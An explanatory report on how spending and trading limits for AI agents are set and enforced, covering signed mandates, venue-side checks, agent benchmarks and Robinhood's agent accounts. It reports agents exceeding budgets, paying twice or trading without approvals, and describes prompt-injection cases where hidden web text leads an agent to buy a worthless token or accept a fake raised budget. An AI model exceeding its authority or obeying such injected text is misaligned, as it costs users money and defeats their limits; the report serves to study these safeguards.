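The solver, not the user, chooses the route, and might trade through one or more pools of tokens or match two users with each other. This resembles a broker's choice of venue, except that the user relies on competition between solvers to produce a good price. The contract ensures that the user receives at least the signed minimum, but it can't ensure that no other solver would have paid more.

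### A $50 million order that stayed within its limit

On 12 March 2026 a user of the lending platform Aave exchanged tokens worth $50.4 million for about $36,000 worth of Aave's own token, AAVE, through CoW Protocol's trading service, CoW Swap. The Block's *Aave and CoW Swap publish dueling post-mortems* (2026) describes the loss as widely considered the largest of its kind.

Three solvers responded with quotes for the order. The best quotes would have returned roughly $5 million to $6 million of AAVE, already a loss of about 90%, because few tokens were available near the market price. CoW's software rejected these quotes because checking them required more computation than an outdated setting allowed. The only quote that passed was for about 329 AAVE, and the software used it to set the order's minimum.

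DeFi Rate's *A $50M Lesson* quotes Aave engineer Martin Grabina as saying that the interface had suggested a tolerance of 1.21% and the user had received 0.7% more than the signed terms required. These figures are consistent, because taking 1.21% off 329 AAVE leaves a minimum of about 325, and the user received 327, according to Rekt's *Price Impact Kills*. At the market price of roughly $110, the user's $50.4 million was worth about 458,000 AAVE.

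The 1.21% tolerance limited only how far the trade could fall below the quote, so it gave no protection against a quote that was itself more than 99% below the market price.

The solvers also failed in a way that a minimum can't prevent. One found a better route and won two auctions in a row, but it never submitted the trade and then stopped bidding. A weaker solver filled the order instead, partly through a pool that held only about $73,000 of tokens. The first solver broke no price limit by failing to submit the trade, just as Hutton broke none by leaving Manning's order unfilled.

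Aave blamed the thin market. It pointed out that the user had seen a warning of a 99.9% price impact and ticked a box accepting a possible total loss. CoW described a chain of technical failures and called a checkbox "a blunt instrument" for such a large sum. If the rejected quotes were genuine, CoW's failures cost the user about $5 million to $6 million, and the user would have lost the other $44 million to $45 million anyway because the order was far too large for the market.

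The two accounts left open how much outside traders had contributed to the loss. The Block cites reports that a bot earned about $9.9 million through a "sandwich attack", buying just before the user and selling just after. Rekt interprets the blockchain records as showing that the bot traded only after the user and did not cause the loss. The user received almost the amount quoted before the trade, which supports Rekt's interpretation.

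Aave has since announced a feature that blocks trades with a price impact above 25% unless the user turns it off in the settings. A 25% impact on this order would still have cost about $12.6 million. If an AI agent places the orders, it should not be able to change that setting. The minimum should also be based on a market price that neither the agent nor the solver supplies. With a minimum 5% below the market price, the contract would have rejected the trade, and the user would have kept the $50.4 million.

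### Checking an AI agent's orders at the venue

People who let an AI agent trade on a blockchain exchange usually give it a signing key, according to Nadeem Bhati, whose *Bounded Authority* (2026) proposes a safer arrangement. Anyone who can manipulate the agent's prompt or memory can influence what it signs. The blockchain could check each order against the user's limits, but it processes transactions in batches, and a fast exchange can't wait for the next batch.

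Bhati therefore puts the check where orders enter the exchange:

1. The user's wallet registers a risk policy on the blockchain and authorizes a temporary key for the agent.
2. The agent proposes an order signed with that key.
3. The exchange's sequencer, the program that receives orders and puts them in sequence, verifies the signature and applies the policy before the order can change anything.
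4. For each order it accepts, the sequencer signs a record of the order, the policy check, any resulting trade, and a digital fingerprint of the data it used for the check.
5. The exchange regularly posts a summary of these records to the blockchain, so that it can't quietly rewrite them.

Outside watchers can rerun the process and challenge the exchange if it accepted an unauthorized order, used bad data or matched orders incorrectly. In Bhati's tests on two Amazon cloud servers, the exchange took a median of 124 microseconds to return a signed acknowledgement. Knight's router averaged one execution every 675 microseconds on 1 August, so a check this fast could have kept up.

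The design comes close to the procedure *V*(*G*, *a*, *e*) for checkable latitude. The registered policy is the grant *G*, the signed order is the action *a*, and the fingerprinted data are the evidence *e*. Two watchers who rerun the check should get the same answer.

Bhati intends the exchange to bear the cost if it accepts an order outside the policy. The proof lets the system "slash" the exchange, or take a deposit that it has put up. This fully protects the user only if the deposit is at least as large as the loss. It is harder to prove that the exchange received an order and ignored it, because the sequencer signs records of the orders it accepts.

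Temporary keys are already in use, but they don't necessarily include financial limits. The *Session delegation payload* of DerivaDEX, a cryptocurrency exchange, lists fields for the wallet's signature, an expiry time, the permitted types of action and the key itself. These fields can restrict an agent to certain actions for a day, but they don't set a maximum price or amount.

A policy can also change while the agent is working. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats the user's declared limits as a ceiling on the agent's authority. That authority can shrink, perhaps because a price feed has become unreliable, and later recover, but only the user can raise the ceiling. An auditor who knows only the ceiling can identify actions that exceeded it, but needs a record of each change to judge whether the other actions were authorized when the agent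 took them.

Software checks of this kind can work reliably in tests. *Vibe-Trading* (2026) describes a system for AI trading agents and tests it on valid actions paired with altered versions that it should block. One group of tests counted the orders that reached a simulated broker. All 250 cases passed, including 74 on trading authority. The valid actions are needed because a program that refused every order would also block every unauthorized one. But the system's developers chose the cases and ran them offline, so the results don't show how well it would withstand an attacker looking for cases they had missed.

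With Bhati's records, a watcher could also prove that the exchange matched an order according to its own rules, which is more than anyone can prove about a broker's handling of a not-held order. But the records wouldn't prove that the agent's decision to trade was sound. Suppose a policy allows $10,000 of purchases a day from a list of approved tokens, and someone hides an instruction on a web page that the agent reads. If the agent follows it and spends $10,000 on a nearly worthless token from the list, its signature is valid, the order is within the policy, and every watcher who reruns the check will approve it.

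## Limits in prompts and limits enforced outside the model

The simplest way to limit an AI agent is to give it an instruction, such as not to spend more than $40. Nothing outside the agent then enforces the limit, so the user depends on the model to follow it, much as a customer depends on a broker to remember a price given over the phone. Since 2025, several groups of researchers have given agents limits in words and counted how often the agents broke them.

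### Budgets in words

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain with one another over 50 products, including electronics, vehicles and real estate. The buyer knew the retail price and its own budget, and its prompt read, "Only accept the deal if it's within budget; otherwise, reject the offer." The seller also knew the estimated wholesale cost and was instructed not to sell below it. Budgets ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost, a level at which the only correct outcome was no deal.

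Buyers exceeded their budgets in 0.36% of cases with GPT-4o-mini, 2.73% with o3 and 11.76% with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. No model overspent when its budget covered the retail price. o3 was the strongest negotiator in the test but still overspent more often than GPT-4o-mini.

Generous budgets caused a different problem. Many buyers revealed their budget when the seller asked for it, and some then paid more than the retail price. GPT-4o-mini, which kept to its budget most reliably, was among the models that overpaid. The average discount also shrank by almost nine percentage points as budgets rose, partly because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can only buy at a discount. But the buyers that overpaid made the same mistake as the broker who bought shares at the customer's $50 limit while another dealer was offering them at $48.

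Newer models keep to their limits more reliably. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,800 negotiations each, giving them a reservation price, the worst price they could accept. Every model negotiated against the same fixed program. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, never committed a critical violation, meaning a breach of the reservation price, a price outside the permitted range or an invalid move. The worst model, Qwen3.6-Plus, committed critical violations in 37 negotiations, or 2.06%. It was also the only model to close a deal when no price suited both sides, once in 600 such negotiations.

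A model that stays within its limit in 1,800 negotiations may still break it in later ones. A model that broke its limit once in 600 negotiations on average would have about a 5% chance of completing 1,800 without a breach. At one breach per 600 negotiations, a company whose agents negotiated a million purchases a year would have more than 1,600 breaches a year.

In the same test, an agent could obey its limits and still get a poor deal. GPT-4o-mini committed no violations, but when a deal was possible it captured only 19% of the available gain, compared with 69% for Claude Opus 4.6. A simple program that moved 30% closer to its limit with each offer captured 39%.

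Sometimes the agent has to work out the limit itself. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) gave buyer and seller agents the formulas for their profits and let them negotiate a quantity and a payment. Across 9,840 negotiations among nine models, the weakest tier accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases and the middle tier in 0.6%, while the flagship models never did. They deliberately left out the approval steps and cost checks that companies use, and they conclude that the weaker models need an automatic profit check.

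*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, on 80 tasks in which they bought data from simulated sellers. The agents had tiny budgets but paid with real digital dollars. Five models made no payment or budget errors, while DeepSeek V4 Pro made at least one in 35% of the tasks. The results do not separate overspending from other errors, the most common of which were paying twice for the same data and paying more than the listed price. BlockRun, which developed the benchmark, also operates the service through which the models ran.

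In one task with a budget of 2.4 cents, a seller asked two agents to pay again for a document they had already bought. Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid another 0.1 cents and spent 1.3 cents in total. Claude Opus 5.5 refused, bought the document it needed from another seller for one cent, and spent 2.2 cents in total. Chen and colleagues gave Sonnet a failing grade and Opus a passing one, although Sonnet spent less. A program that checked only the budget would have approved both agents' spending. To block the repeat payment, it would also have needed a list of earlier purchases.

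Penalties don't reliably stop violations either. The simulated marketplace in *Business Arena* (2026) fines agents that trade without required approvals. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 incurred no fines, but DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 17.4 violations and $39,650 in fines. The marketplace let these trades go ahead. If it had blocked them, no model could have made an unapproved trade.

An obedient model can also be misled. A shop might claim on its web page that the user has just raised the budget to $60. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that may influence an agent's decisions from the authority to change what it may do. A language model receives both as text and has to tell them apart, while a program outside the model can read the limit from a file that the shop cannot edit.

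### A signed mandate

Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, proposes such a file, called a mandate, which the principal signs digitally. It has eight parts:

*M* = (*id*, *P*, *A*, Σ, Γ, *V*, *D*, σ)

Suppose a user tells an agent on a Monday, "Buy up to 200 units below $40 by Friday, timing is yours." The units are printer cartridges with the product code K12. The instruction could become this mandate:

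| Part | What it contains | Entry for this instruction |
|---|---|---|
| *id* | A unique identifier | Order-1207 |
| *P* | The principal, with proof of identity | The user, with a digital certificate |
| *A* | The agent's key, deployment and model version | The user's purchasing agent |
| Σ | The scope, which is a list of grants | One grant, set out below |
| Γ | Conditions such as the time of day or a declared purpose | Purpose: office supplies |
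| *V* | The period of validity | Monday 9 a.m. to Friday 5 p.m., New York time |
| *D* | Whether the agent may issue sub-mandates to other agents | No sub-mandates |
| σ | The principal's signature over all the other parts | The user's signature |

Each grant has four parts of its own:

| Part of the grant | Entry for this instruction |
|---|---|
| Tool | place_order |
| Parameter constraints | Item is K12; currency is US dollars; quantity is 1 to 200; unit price is $0.01 to $39.99 |
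| Oversight class | Auto |
| Quota | 200 cartridges in total |

The oversight class can be "auto" (the call goes ahead), "confirm" (the call waits for a person's approval) or "forbid". Without the quota, the agent could order 200 cartridges ten times.

A proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its tools, enforces the mandate. The agent connects to the proxy through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving AI agents access to tools. The tools accept connections only from the proxy, so the agent can't bypass it. For each call, the proxy checks the signature, the dates, the conditions, the tool, every parameter constraint and the remaining quota. If the agent has already bought 120 cartridges, the proxy allows an order for 80 more but refuses one for 100.

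The proxy also refuses any call that no grant covers, and it stops approving calls if its list of withdrawn mandates is out of date. It uses no language model to make these decisions. A call that needs confirmation appears on a person's screen beside the clause that requires it.

Racioppi's decision rule can give the wrong result when a call matches two grants, because the proxy permits the call if any matching grant is marked "auto". If a user allowed orders from all suppliers and added a second grant forbidding one of them, the proxy would still permit orders from that supplier. The rule should check for prohibitions first.

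### Why the language is weak

Mandato's constraints can require a parameter to equal a value, appear on a list, fall within a numeric range, start with certain characters, or be present or absent. They cannot run loops or call other programs. Racioppi wants the proxy to be able to explain each check in one line, so that the authorization does not "itself become an unauditable program". Two checkers with the same mandate, call and remaining quota should therefore reach the same answer.

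Because each constraint applies to one named parameter, a user can't require the sum of price and shipping to be below $40 if a shop lists them separately. The user also can't set a limit such as "no more than 5% above the average price at three shops." The tool would have to calculate the total or the percentage and supply it as a separate parameter, and the user would then have to trust the tool's calculation.

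The proxy logs every decision. Each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so an old entry that was changed would no longer match its fingerprint. An outside service regularly timestamps the log, although a dishonest operator could still suppress entries made since the last timestamp. If the user later decides that an order the proxy refused at $40.50 would have been fine, the approval becomes a new entry and the refusal stays on record.

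Racioppi reports no test results, because the system is still under construction. Under the evaluation plan, the proxy should add no more than 5% of a tool's median running time in 95% of calls that need no confirmation. The plan also requires a log entry for every call, even if the proxy crashes and restarts. Other planned tests would measure how long people take to confirm calls, how often they give up, and what share of organizations' real authorization needs the language can express. That share would show whether the weak language is good enough in practice.

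### What the example leaves unexpressed

The mandate contains every number in the user's instruction but leaves out much of what the user probably meant.

| Words | In the mandate | Still unexpressed |
|---|---|---|
| "up to 200" | A quota of 200 | Whether the user needs all 200 or would be happy with none |
| "units" | Product code K12 | Whether an equivalent cartridge would do |
| "below $40" | A maximum of $39.99 | Whether tax and shipping count, and how hard to look for a lower price |
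| "by Friday" | Expiry at 5 p.m. on Friday | Whether the cartridges must arrive by Friday |
| "timing is yours" | "Auto", with no other time limits | What would count as a sensible time to buy |

A more careful mandate could settle the questions about equivalent products, shipping and delivery if the tool supplied the right parameters. The shop also has to publish the information an agent needs to compare the product with the mandate. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) describes web pages that an agent can read but that don't contain enough of this information.

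The other gaps resemble those in a not-held order with a price limit. The proxy would allow the agent to buy all 200 cartridges at $39.99 on Monday even if another shop was selling them at $34, and it would also allow the agent to buy nothing all week. Racioppi acknowledges that the constraints limit authority but not judgment. To judge the timing, the user would need a benchmark from outside the agent, such as the week's prices at several shops.

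The agent also fills in the parameters. If it enters $39.99 and the shop charges $52, the user pays more than the proxy approved. Mandato logs what the tool returns but doesn't control what the tool does, so the user also needs a limit on the payment itself.

### Mandates for sellers and payment firms

A seller can't see a mandate that stays inside the user's proxy, so it must rely on the agent's claim that the user authorized the purchase. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) gives the agent a signed mandate to show the seller. Google has donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. Version 0.2, which PPC Land dates to 28 April 2026, added support for purchases that an agent completes while the user is absent.

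For such a purchase, the user first approves an "open" mandate containing constraints. AP2's *Agent Authorization* requires the user to do this on a "trusted surface", such as a confirmation screen that the language model can't operate. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs a "closed" mandate for that transaction and presents both mandates. The checker confirms that the closed mandate satisfies every constraint in the open one, and must treat any constraint it doesn't recognize as failed.

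AP2 also separates what the user is buying from how the user is paying. In the cartridge example, a checkout mandate for the seller would list the acceptable products and shops, and a payment mandate for the payment firms would contain the budget. According to the payments company Eco, a payment mandate can limit the amount, the payee, the payment method, the dates and how often the agent may buy.

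*Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)* (Kroehl, 2026) organizes the same information differently. The mandate defines what the agent may do, the constraints limit how it may do it, and the validity block sets when. The document is one author's independent submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. It is a draft, not an adopted standard, and expires in March 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

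| | Mandato | AP2 version 0.2 | IETF draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | The principal's proxy | The seller and payment firms | Whoever receives the agent's request |
| Price cap | A numeric range for a parameter | An amount range | A maximum value per transaction, or a range in a grant |
| Total spending | A quota | A budget | No standard field |
| Expiry | A period of validity | An expiry time and a range of purchase dates | Start and end times, with optional single use |
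| Sub-delegation | The sub-mandate must be no wider and need no less oversight | Every open mandate in the chain applies | No new actions or higher caps, and a maximum number of links |

Kroehl also defines optional grants, in an even more limited language than Mandato's. A constraint can require an exact value, a value from a list, or a whole number within a range, so the $39.99 cap is written as 3,999 cents. The checker looks first for a grant that forbids the action, then goes through the others in order. A user could allow purchases up to $39.99 and add a second grant that holds purchases up to $45 for approval. A $38 cartridge would pass, a $43 one would be held, and a $46 one would fail. If the user listed the two grants in the opposite order, the $38 purchase would be held too.

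### Who keeps count

A cap on one purchase can be checked using only the mandate and that purchase, but checking a cap on total spending also requires knowing about earlier purchases. Under AP2, the checker returns a signed receipt after each transaction, and the agent uses it to reduce the amount left on the open mandate. A faulty or dishonest agent could skip this step and reuse the mandate at a second shop, much as it could spend its full limit at each of two brokers.

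A payment firm that sees all the purchases could keep count instead, but some of the software for this is unfinished. According to Farigate's documentation, its gateway for checking these mandates records budgets and limits on repeat purchases but doesn't yet enforce them.

Kroehl deliberately leaves running totals out of the grants. Two checkers given the same mandate and transaction must produce identical results, which they couldn't do if only one had a record of an earlier purchase. As a result, the grants can't stop an agent from spending $39 a thousand times. An auditor could have both a total and a repeatable check if each purchase record included a signed figure for the amount already spent, supplied by someone other than the agent.

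### Passing authority to another agent

An agent may hand part of its task to a second agent, as when the purchasing agent asks a specialist to negotiate with shops. Many online services handle permissions with OAuth, a standard that lets one program act in a user's account without knowing the password. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) point out that an OAuth permission is fixed once the service issues it, and that a chain of agents would need several nested permissions. They propose treating delegation more like a contract, with terms such as "expires in 10 seconds" that the system checks each time an agent acts.

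All three mandate formats require authority to stay the same or shrink as it passes down the chain. In the IETF draft, a user could let the purchasing agent delegate once, to an agent that couldn't delegate further. The second agent's price cap couldn't exceed the first agent's, and its mandate couldn't last longer. Mandato also stops an agent from removing a requirement for human approval. If the purchasing agent has to ask before each order, so does any agent it appoints.

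But several sub-mandates can together exceed the original mandate, even if each is narrower. Suppose the purchasing agent has a quota of 200 cartridges and gives two specialists quotas of 150 each. The specialists could then buy 300 between them. Racioppi lists the interaction between quotas and delegation as an unresolved design question. The obvious solution is to count every purchase against the original quota.

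The counter must also include orders still in progress, or both specialists could order 150 cartridges at the same time. Zhou and Zhang note that Bounded Agents, a system that tracks budgets across a session, relies on deciding requests one at a time for its guarantee.

### Act, ask or abstain

Mandato's "confirm" class lets a principal set a range in which the agent has to ask. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) makes asking part of a broader idea, the delegation envelope, which is the set of actions a principal has authorized in advance. The agent acts inside the envelope, asks at its edge, and outside it either refers the decision to someone else or abstains.

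An action *a* is inside the envelope *D* if it passes four tests:

*D* = {*a* : σ(*a*) and ε(*a*) and π(*a*) and ι(*a*)}

Here σ, which is unrelated to Mandato's signature, tests whether the action fits the task. The other tests cover the evidence (ε), the method (π) and the agent's authority (ι). When rebooking a business trip, for example, the agent may act alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. It must also use airline data less than 15 minutes old. An agent that relied on yesterday's fare would fail the evidence test even if the new flight was within the price limit.

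The point at which the agent should ask needs a more exact definition. Armesto and Kolb say that the agent should ask about a fare increase near the cap, but they don't define "near", and the rules in their example allow increases up to $200 and refer anything higher to a person. In Mandato, a user could set that point with two grants, one that allows increases up to $180 automatically and another that requires confirmation for increases up to $250. The proxy would refuse anything above $250.

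Users may want an agent to ask them even when explicit rules already cover the case. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) cites a study of purchasing agents in which people tended to choose "ask" in such cases. The paper suggests learning each person's boundary from their past judgments instead of having them write a policy. The learned boundary might match the user's wishes better, but an auditor would have no written limit to compare with the purchase.

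A second version of the envelope uses probabilities. The agent may act if it is likely enough that the action passes all four tests, and the required probability rises with the harm a mistake could cause. Suppose holding a seat on a flight requires 90% and buying the ticket requires 99%. An agent that is 95% sure the flight meets the rules could hold the seat but would have to ask before buying. If the agent estimates the probability itself, an overconfident agent gives itself more authority. Two checkers using different models could also disagree about whether the purchase was allowed.

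The envelope also has to cover sequences of actions. A company might let an employee prepare payments and approve payments but not do both for the same payment, so that nobody can pay themselves unnoticed. An AI agent with both permissions would pass a check on each step even if it prepared and approved the same payment, so the check has to consider the whole sequence and who carried out each part. Armesto and Kolb propose ways to measure whether clearer rules help agents, but they have not run the experiments.

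### Keeping the limit from the seller

A checker needs the user's highest price, but a seller who learns it can charge exactly that. FIX lets a customer hide part of a price limit from other traders, but an AI agent that negotiates in conversation can reveal its limit to the seller.

One test in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) has an agent sell a used car with an asking price of $15,000. The owner would accept $12,000 but tells the agent not to reveal this, and the buyer begins by asking for the lowest price. *MAGPIE* (2025) tested how much private information agents leaked in negotiations. Explicitly telling them to keep it secret reduced leakage by only 4.1 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both are older models, so current ones may do better.

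An agent can reveal its limit without ever mentioning it. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) points out that what a buyer's agent says depends on what the user has told it, so a seller can look for clues in the conversation. The offers alone may be enough. Suppose the agent's limit is $40 and each new offer closes 30% of the remaining gap, as one of the simple programs in Zhang and colleagues' test did. The agent offers $30.00, then $33.00, then $35.10. The increases are $3.00 and $2.10, so the second is 70% of the first. If the pattern continues, the increases will total $3.00/(1 − 0.7), or $10. The seller can add that to the first offer of $30 and infer that the limit is $40, although the agent has never offered more than $35.10.

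*Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) makes the same point with the example of a woman whose agent can spend up to $3,000 on health insurance. The agent uses a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing the data behind it, so the insurer can't see the budget directly. But the agent raises its offers by smaller and smaller amounts, which still suggests a figure close to $3,000.

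The paper's remedy is to make the offers partly random. It uses differential privacy, which requires two nearby budgets to produce similar offers. For budgets of $2,900 and $3,000, for example, the probability of any set of offer sequences under one can be at most *e*^ε times its probability under the other, plus a small number δ. The smaller ε and δ are, the less the seller learns. The guarantee covers only nearby budgets, so the seller might still be able to tell $3,000 from $1,000. The paper proves that its method eventually settles on a price and reports that the agent still negotiates well. But random offers would make it harder for an auditor to tell a deliberate strategy from a poor one.

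Showing the seller a mandate can undo this protection. An envelope in the IETF draft is a single signed document, so a seller who receives one can read the maximum transaction value. Anyone who holds the record of the check can also see both the price and the bound. Giving a negotiating agent a lower cap does not help either. If the purchasing agent may pay $40 and gives the negotiator a limit of $36, the seller has to retrieve the purchasing agent's envelope to verify the chain, and can read the $40 limit there.

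AP2 sends the payment mandate, which contains the budget, to the payment firms rather than directly to the seller. One of these firms is the seller's own payment processor, so the user has to trust it not to pass the budget on. The seller also commits to a price by signing the checkout before the agent presents its mandate. If the seller then learned the budget, it could still use that information the next time the agent came to buy.

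AP2 also supports selective disclosure, which lets the agent reveal parts of a signed mandate while showing only digital fingerprints of the rest. If the user has approved ten shops, the agent can show each shop only its own entry. This works well for lists, but a price cap is harder to hide because nobody can check a price of $36.80 against a number they can't see.

One solution would be for the user to sign ten separate caps, from $31 to $40, and for the agent to reveal only the lowest one that covers the agreed price. For a purchase at $36.80, the agent would show "up to $37", proving to the checker that the price is authorized without revealing whether the user would have paid more. The seller might still infer something about the user's maximum from the number of hidden entries, so the user would need to add dummy entries. AP2 allows new types of constraint, so someone could add this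 one.

With Mandato, the user's own proxy does the checking, so the seller doesn't need to see the mandate. But the seller can still learn the cap from refusals. Suppose the seller knows the cap is between $0 and $100. It quotes $50, and if the agent replies that this is over its limit, it tries $25, halving the range each time. If the agent answers every quote truthfully, the seller can find the cap to the cent in 14 quotes. The agent should decline without giving a reason, and it should sometimes decline prices within the cap.

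## Brokerage accounts operated by AI agents

On 27 May 2026 the US broker Robinhood began letting customers connect an outside AI agent, such as Claude or ChatGPT, to an account in which the agent can place trades. Customers give the agent instructions in ordinary language. One sample instruction on Robinhood's support page *Agentic Trading overview* is to buy $100 of a stock called ROAR every time it falls at least 2% in a day. Another is to build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain.

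The ROAR instruction works like a repeating conditional order, because the customer has fixed the stock, the amount and the trigger. The portfolio instruction lets the agent choose the stocks, amounts, prices and times, much as a customer with a discretionary account lets a broker choose them. Robinhood's older assistant, Cortex, could fill in an order, but under the *Cortex Agreement* the customer had to review the details and tap a final confirmation button.

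### From outside agents to built-in ones

In its launch announcement, Robinhood (2026) said an outside agent could trade only with money the customer had deposited in a separate account. The customer would get a notification of every trade and could disconnect the agent at any time. Agents would preview orders for the customer "when appropriate".

The same day, Robinhood launched a credit card for AI agents with tighter controls. The customer set a spending limit and could require approval of every purchase. An agent could therefore need approval to buy $50 of cake ingredients but not to buy $5,000 of shares.

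An agent could place trades without confirmation if the customer had told it to act without asking. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, a support page from June, lists separate tools for simulating and placing an order but doesn't say that simulation is required. The requirement to ask first therefore seems to have been a limit set in the agent's prompt.

On 29 September Robinhood (2026) announced built-in agents. Customers set one up in the app by choosing a model and opening a dedicated account, and they approve each trade unless they turn that setting off. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that all of Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers would have access that week, but the company's announcement promised the agents "soon" to eligible US customers. By 31 October, Robinhood's product page, *Put institutional power to work*, was inviting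 customers to get started in the app but still listed Loops, standing instructions that an agent carries out repeatedly, as coming soon.

### Bounds, checks and notices

| Control | Agents and dates | Type | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate funded account | Outside agents from 27 May; built-in agents from their launch | Bound on the money the agent can use | What the agent buys and how often it trades |
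| Permitted assets | Shares only in June; options and crypto by November | Bound on the kind of trade | Which shares, options or tokens |
| Limit on trade size | Built-in agents, reported on 29 September | Bound on each trade | The number of trades |
| Order preview | Outside agents from 27 May | Check, if the agent carries it out | Whether the agent shows the order first |
| Trade approval | Built-in agents, on by default; not yet available to all customers with outside agents in November | Check before each trade | Whether the customer understands the trade |
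| Notification and activity feed | Outside agents from 27 May | Notice after the trade | Everything about the trade |
| Disconnection | Outside agents from 27 May | Withdrawal of authority | Orders the agent has already sent |

The separate account is the strongest of these controls. If a customer deposits $2,000 in it and keeps $50,000 elsewhere at Robinhood, the agent cannot trade with the $50,000, however badly it misreads its instructions. Borrowing would weaken this limit. In a pre-release version for employees who tested the built-in agent, Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement* warns that an agent account with margin can lose more than the initial investment.

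The bound restricts the agent's use of money but not its access to information. An outside agent can read the positions, balances and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. Someone who tricked the agent with a hidden instruction on a web page might learn what the customer owns even though the agent could not sell it.

A limit on trade size does little to restrict an agent that trades often, as Knight Capital's router showed. The employee agreement describes automations that can run as often as every minute. If an automation limited to $200 a trade bought a stock one minute, sold it the next and could reuse the proceeds immediately, it could make 195 purchases totaling $39,000 in a normal 390-minute session.

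Requiring the customer to approve each trade would stop this, if only because few people would approve 390 of them. But a customer who wants an agent to trade overnight has to turn approval off, and then gets only a notice after each trade.

### What happens after disconnection

Disconnecting an agent stops it from sending new orders but may leave old ones open. Suppose the agent has placed a limit order to buy 100 shares of XYZ at $45, and the customer disconnects the agent at noon. If the order is still open when the price falls to $45 at three o'clock, it can fill.

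Robinhood updated its public customer agreement on 30 September 2026, according to its *Disclosure Library*, which lists no separate agreement for agents. The launch announcement and support pages don't explain what happens to open orders when a customer disconnects an agent. Under the employee agreement, disabling the agent does not cancel any order that Robinhood has already received, and the customer remains bound by that order. Those terms don't apply to the public, but a customer who disconnects an agent should still check for open orders.

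Automatic cancellation would also be risky. If the agent had bought XYZ at $100 and placed a stop order to sell at $90, cancelling everything would remove the customer's protection. It would be safer for the app to show the open orders at disconnection and let the customer choose which to keep.

### Usage and rivals

According to The Information, customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July, and some appeared to use them mainly for research. Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts on 29 September. A page on the comparison website Finder, current in November, listed about 200,000 accounts and more than $1.6 billion of trading. The last two counts may conflict rather than show further growth, because Finder cites the same source for its count as for the September announcement.

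Trading of $1.6 billion across 200,000 accounts averages $8,000 per account. This doesn't show how much money customers entrusted to their agents, because an agent that bought and sold a $200 position 20 times would generate $8,000 of trading.

Roberts reports that agents were "transacting" on Robinhood nearly 30 million times a day in late September. In Robinhood's announcement, that figure is for uses of its tools, including price lookups, so it doesn't show how many were trades. It averages about 200 tool uses a day for each of the 150,000 accounts.

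Several rivals launched similar services in the same months. According to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026), the broker Public first rolled out its Agents service on 31 March, and the crypto exchange Coinbase launched its agent tool on 11 June. Roberts includes Public among the firms that let customers connect outside agents, but Finder says Public keeps the AI inside its own app.

SoFi's Composer gives the software much less discretion. It carries out predefined strategies that the customer has reviewed, so an auditor can compare each trade with the strategy. Customers using Robinhood's agents can also start with a precise rule like the one for ROAR, but they don't have to.

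### Who answers for the agent's decisions

Robinhood classes an agent account as self-directed, and its support page states that "all investment decisions are yours", even when an agent places the order. The customer assumes all the risk. An October 2025 version of Robinhood's *Crypto Customer Agreement*, since revised, describes a similar division of roles. Robinhood is the customer's agent for carrying out directions from the customer or an authorized delegate, and a customer who gives a third party access does so at their own risk.

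Suppose a customer tells an agent to buy $200 of Ford stock and the agent orders $2,000. A human agent who did this would have exceeded their actual authority, and the customer could claim the loss from them. An outside AI agent has no money of its own, so the customer would have to claim the loss from the agent's developer or from Robinhood.

Robinhood has a reasonable defense if the order came from an outside agent that the customer had connected, because Robinhood had no way of knowing about the $200 limit. Agency law generally protects a seller who deals with an agent without knowing the principal's private instructions, and Robinhood is in a similar position.

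This defense is weaker for a built-in agent, because the customer gives the instruction in Robinhood's own app. In the employee test, Robinhood logged every prompt, response and action. If it keeps similar logs for the public service, it has both the $200 instruction and the $2,000 order, and a program could compare them before the trade. Even at the May launch, Robinhood said its support team could review what the customer had asked an agent to do and what the agent had done, and help resolve disputes, but it did not promise a refund if the two differed.

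Roberts reports that Robinhood does not consider hosting agents to be giving financial advice. The company compares an agent's suggestions and actions to what customers might get from the internet or a friend. The comparison works better for suggestions than for actions, because a friend who recommends Ford leaves the customer to decide, while an agent with approvals turned off buys the shares.

Lawyers at the law firm Husch Blackwell argue on LexBlog that Robinhood's disclosures leave the harder regulatory questions open. If an agent's trades count as investment advice, the adviser could be the developer, the broker that deploys the agent, or a firm that licenses it to customers. They expect that the SEC may have to decide case by case, and that developers, platforms and users will dispute who is responsible for harm.

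Many rules against fraud and manipulation depend on intent. Spoofing means placing an order with the intention of cancelling it before anyone can trade with it. An agent that places and cancels 100 orders in an hour may be trying to mislead other traders, or it may be reacting to new prices. The employee agreement makes the customer responsible for the agent's manipulative trading, even if the customer didn't intend it. That term can allocate losses between Robinhood and the customer, but a regulator would still have to prove intent.

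### Does FINRA Rule 3260 apply?

FINRA Rule 3260, which requires written authorization and supervision for discretionary trading, applies to member firms and their representatives, not to a customer's own AI agent. If a customer connects Claude to a Robinhood account and tells it to invest $5,000 for growth, the most natural reading is that Claude is the customer's own tool for making investment decisions. Robinhood receives specific orders and does not choose what to buy. The futures regulator's equivalent rule expressly allows someone the customer has chosen to control an account to specify the trades.

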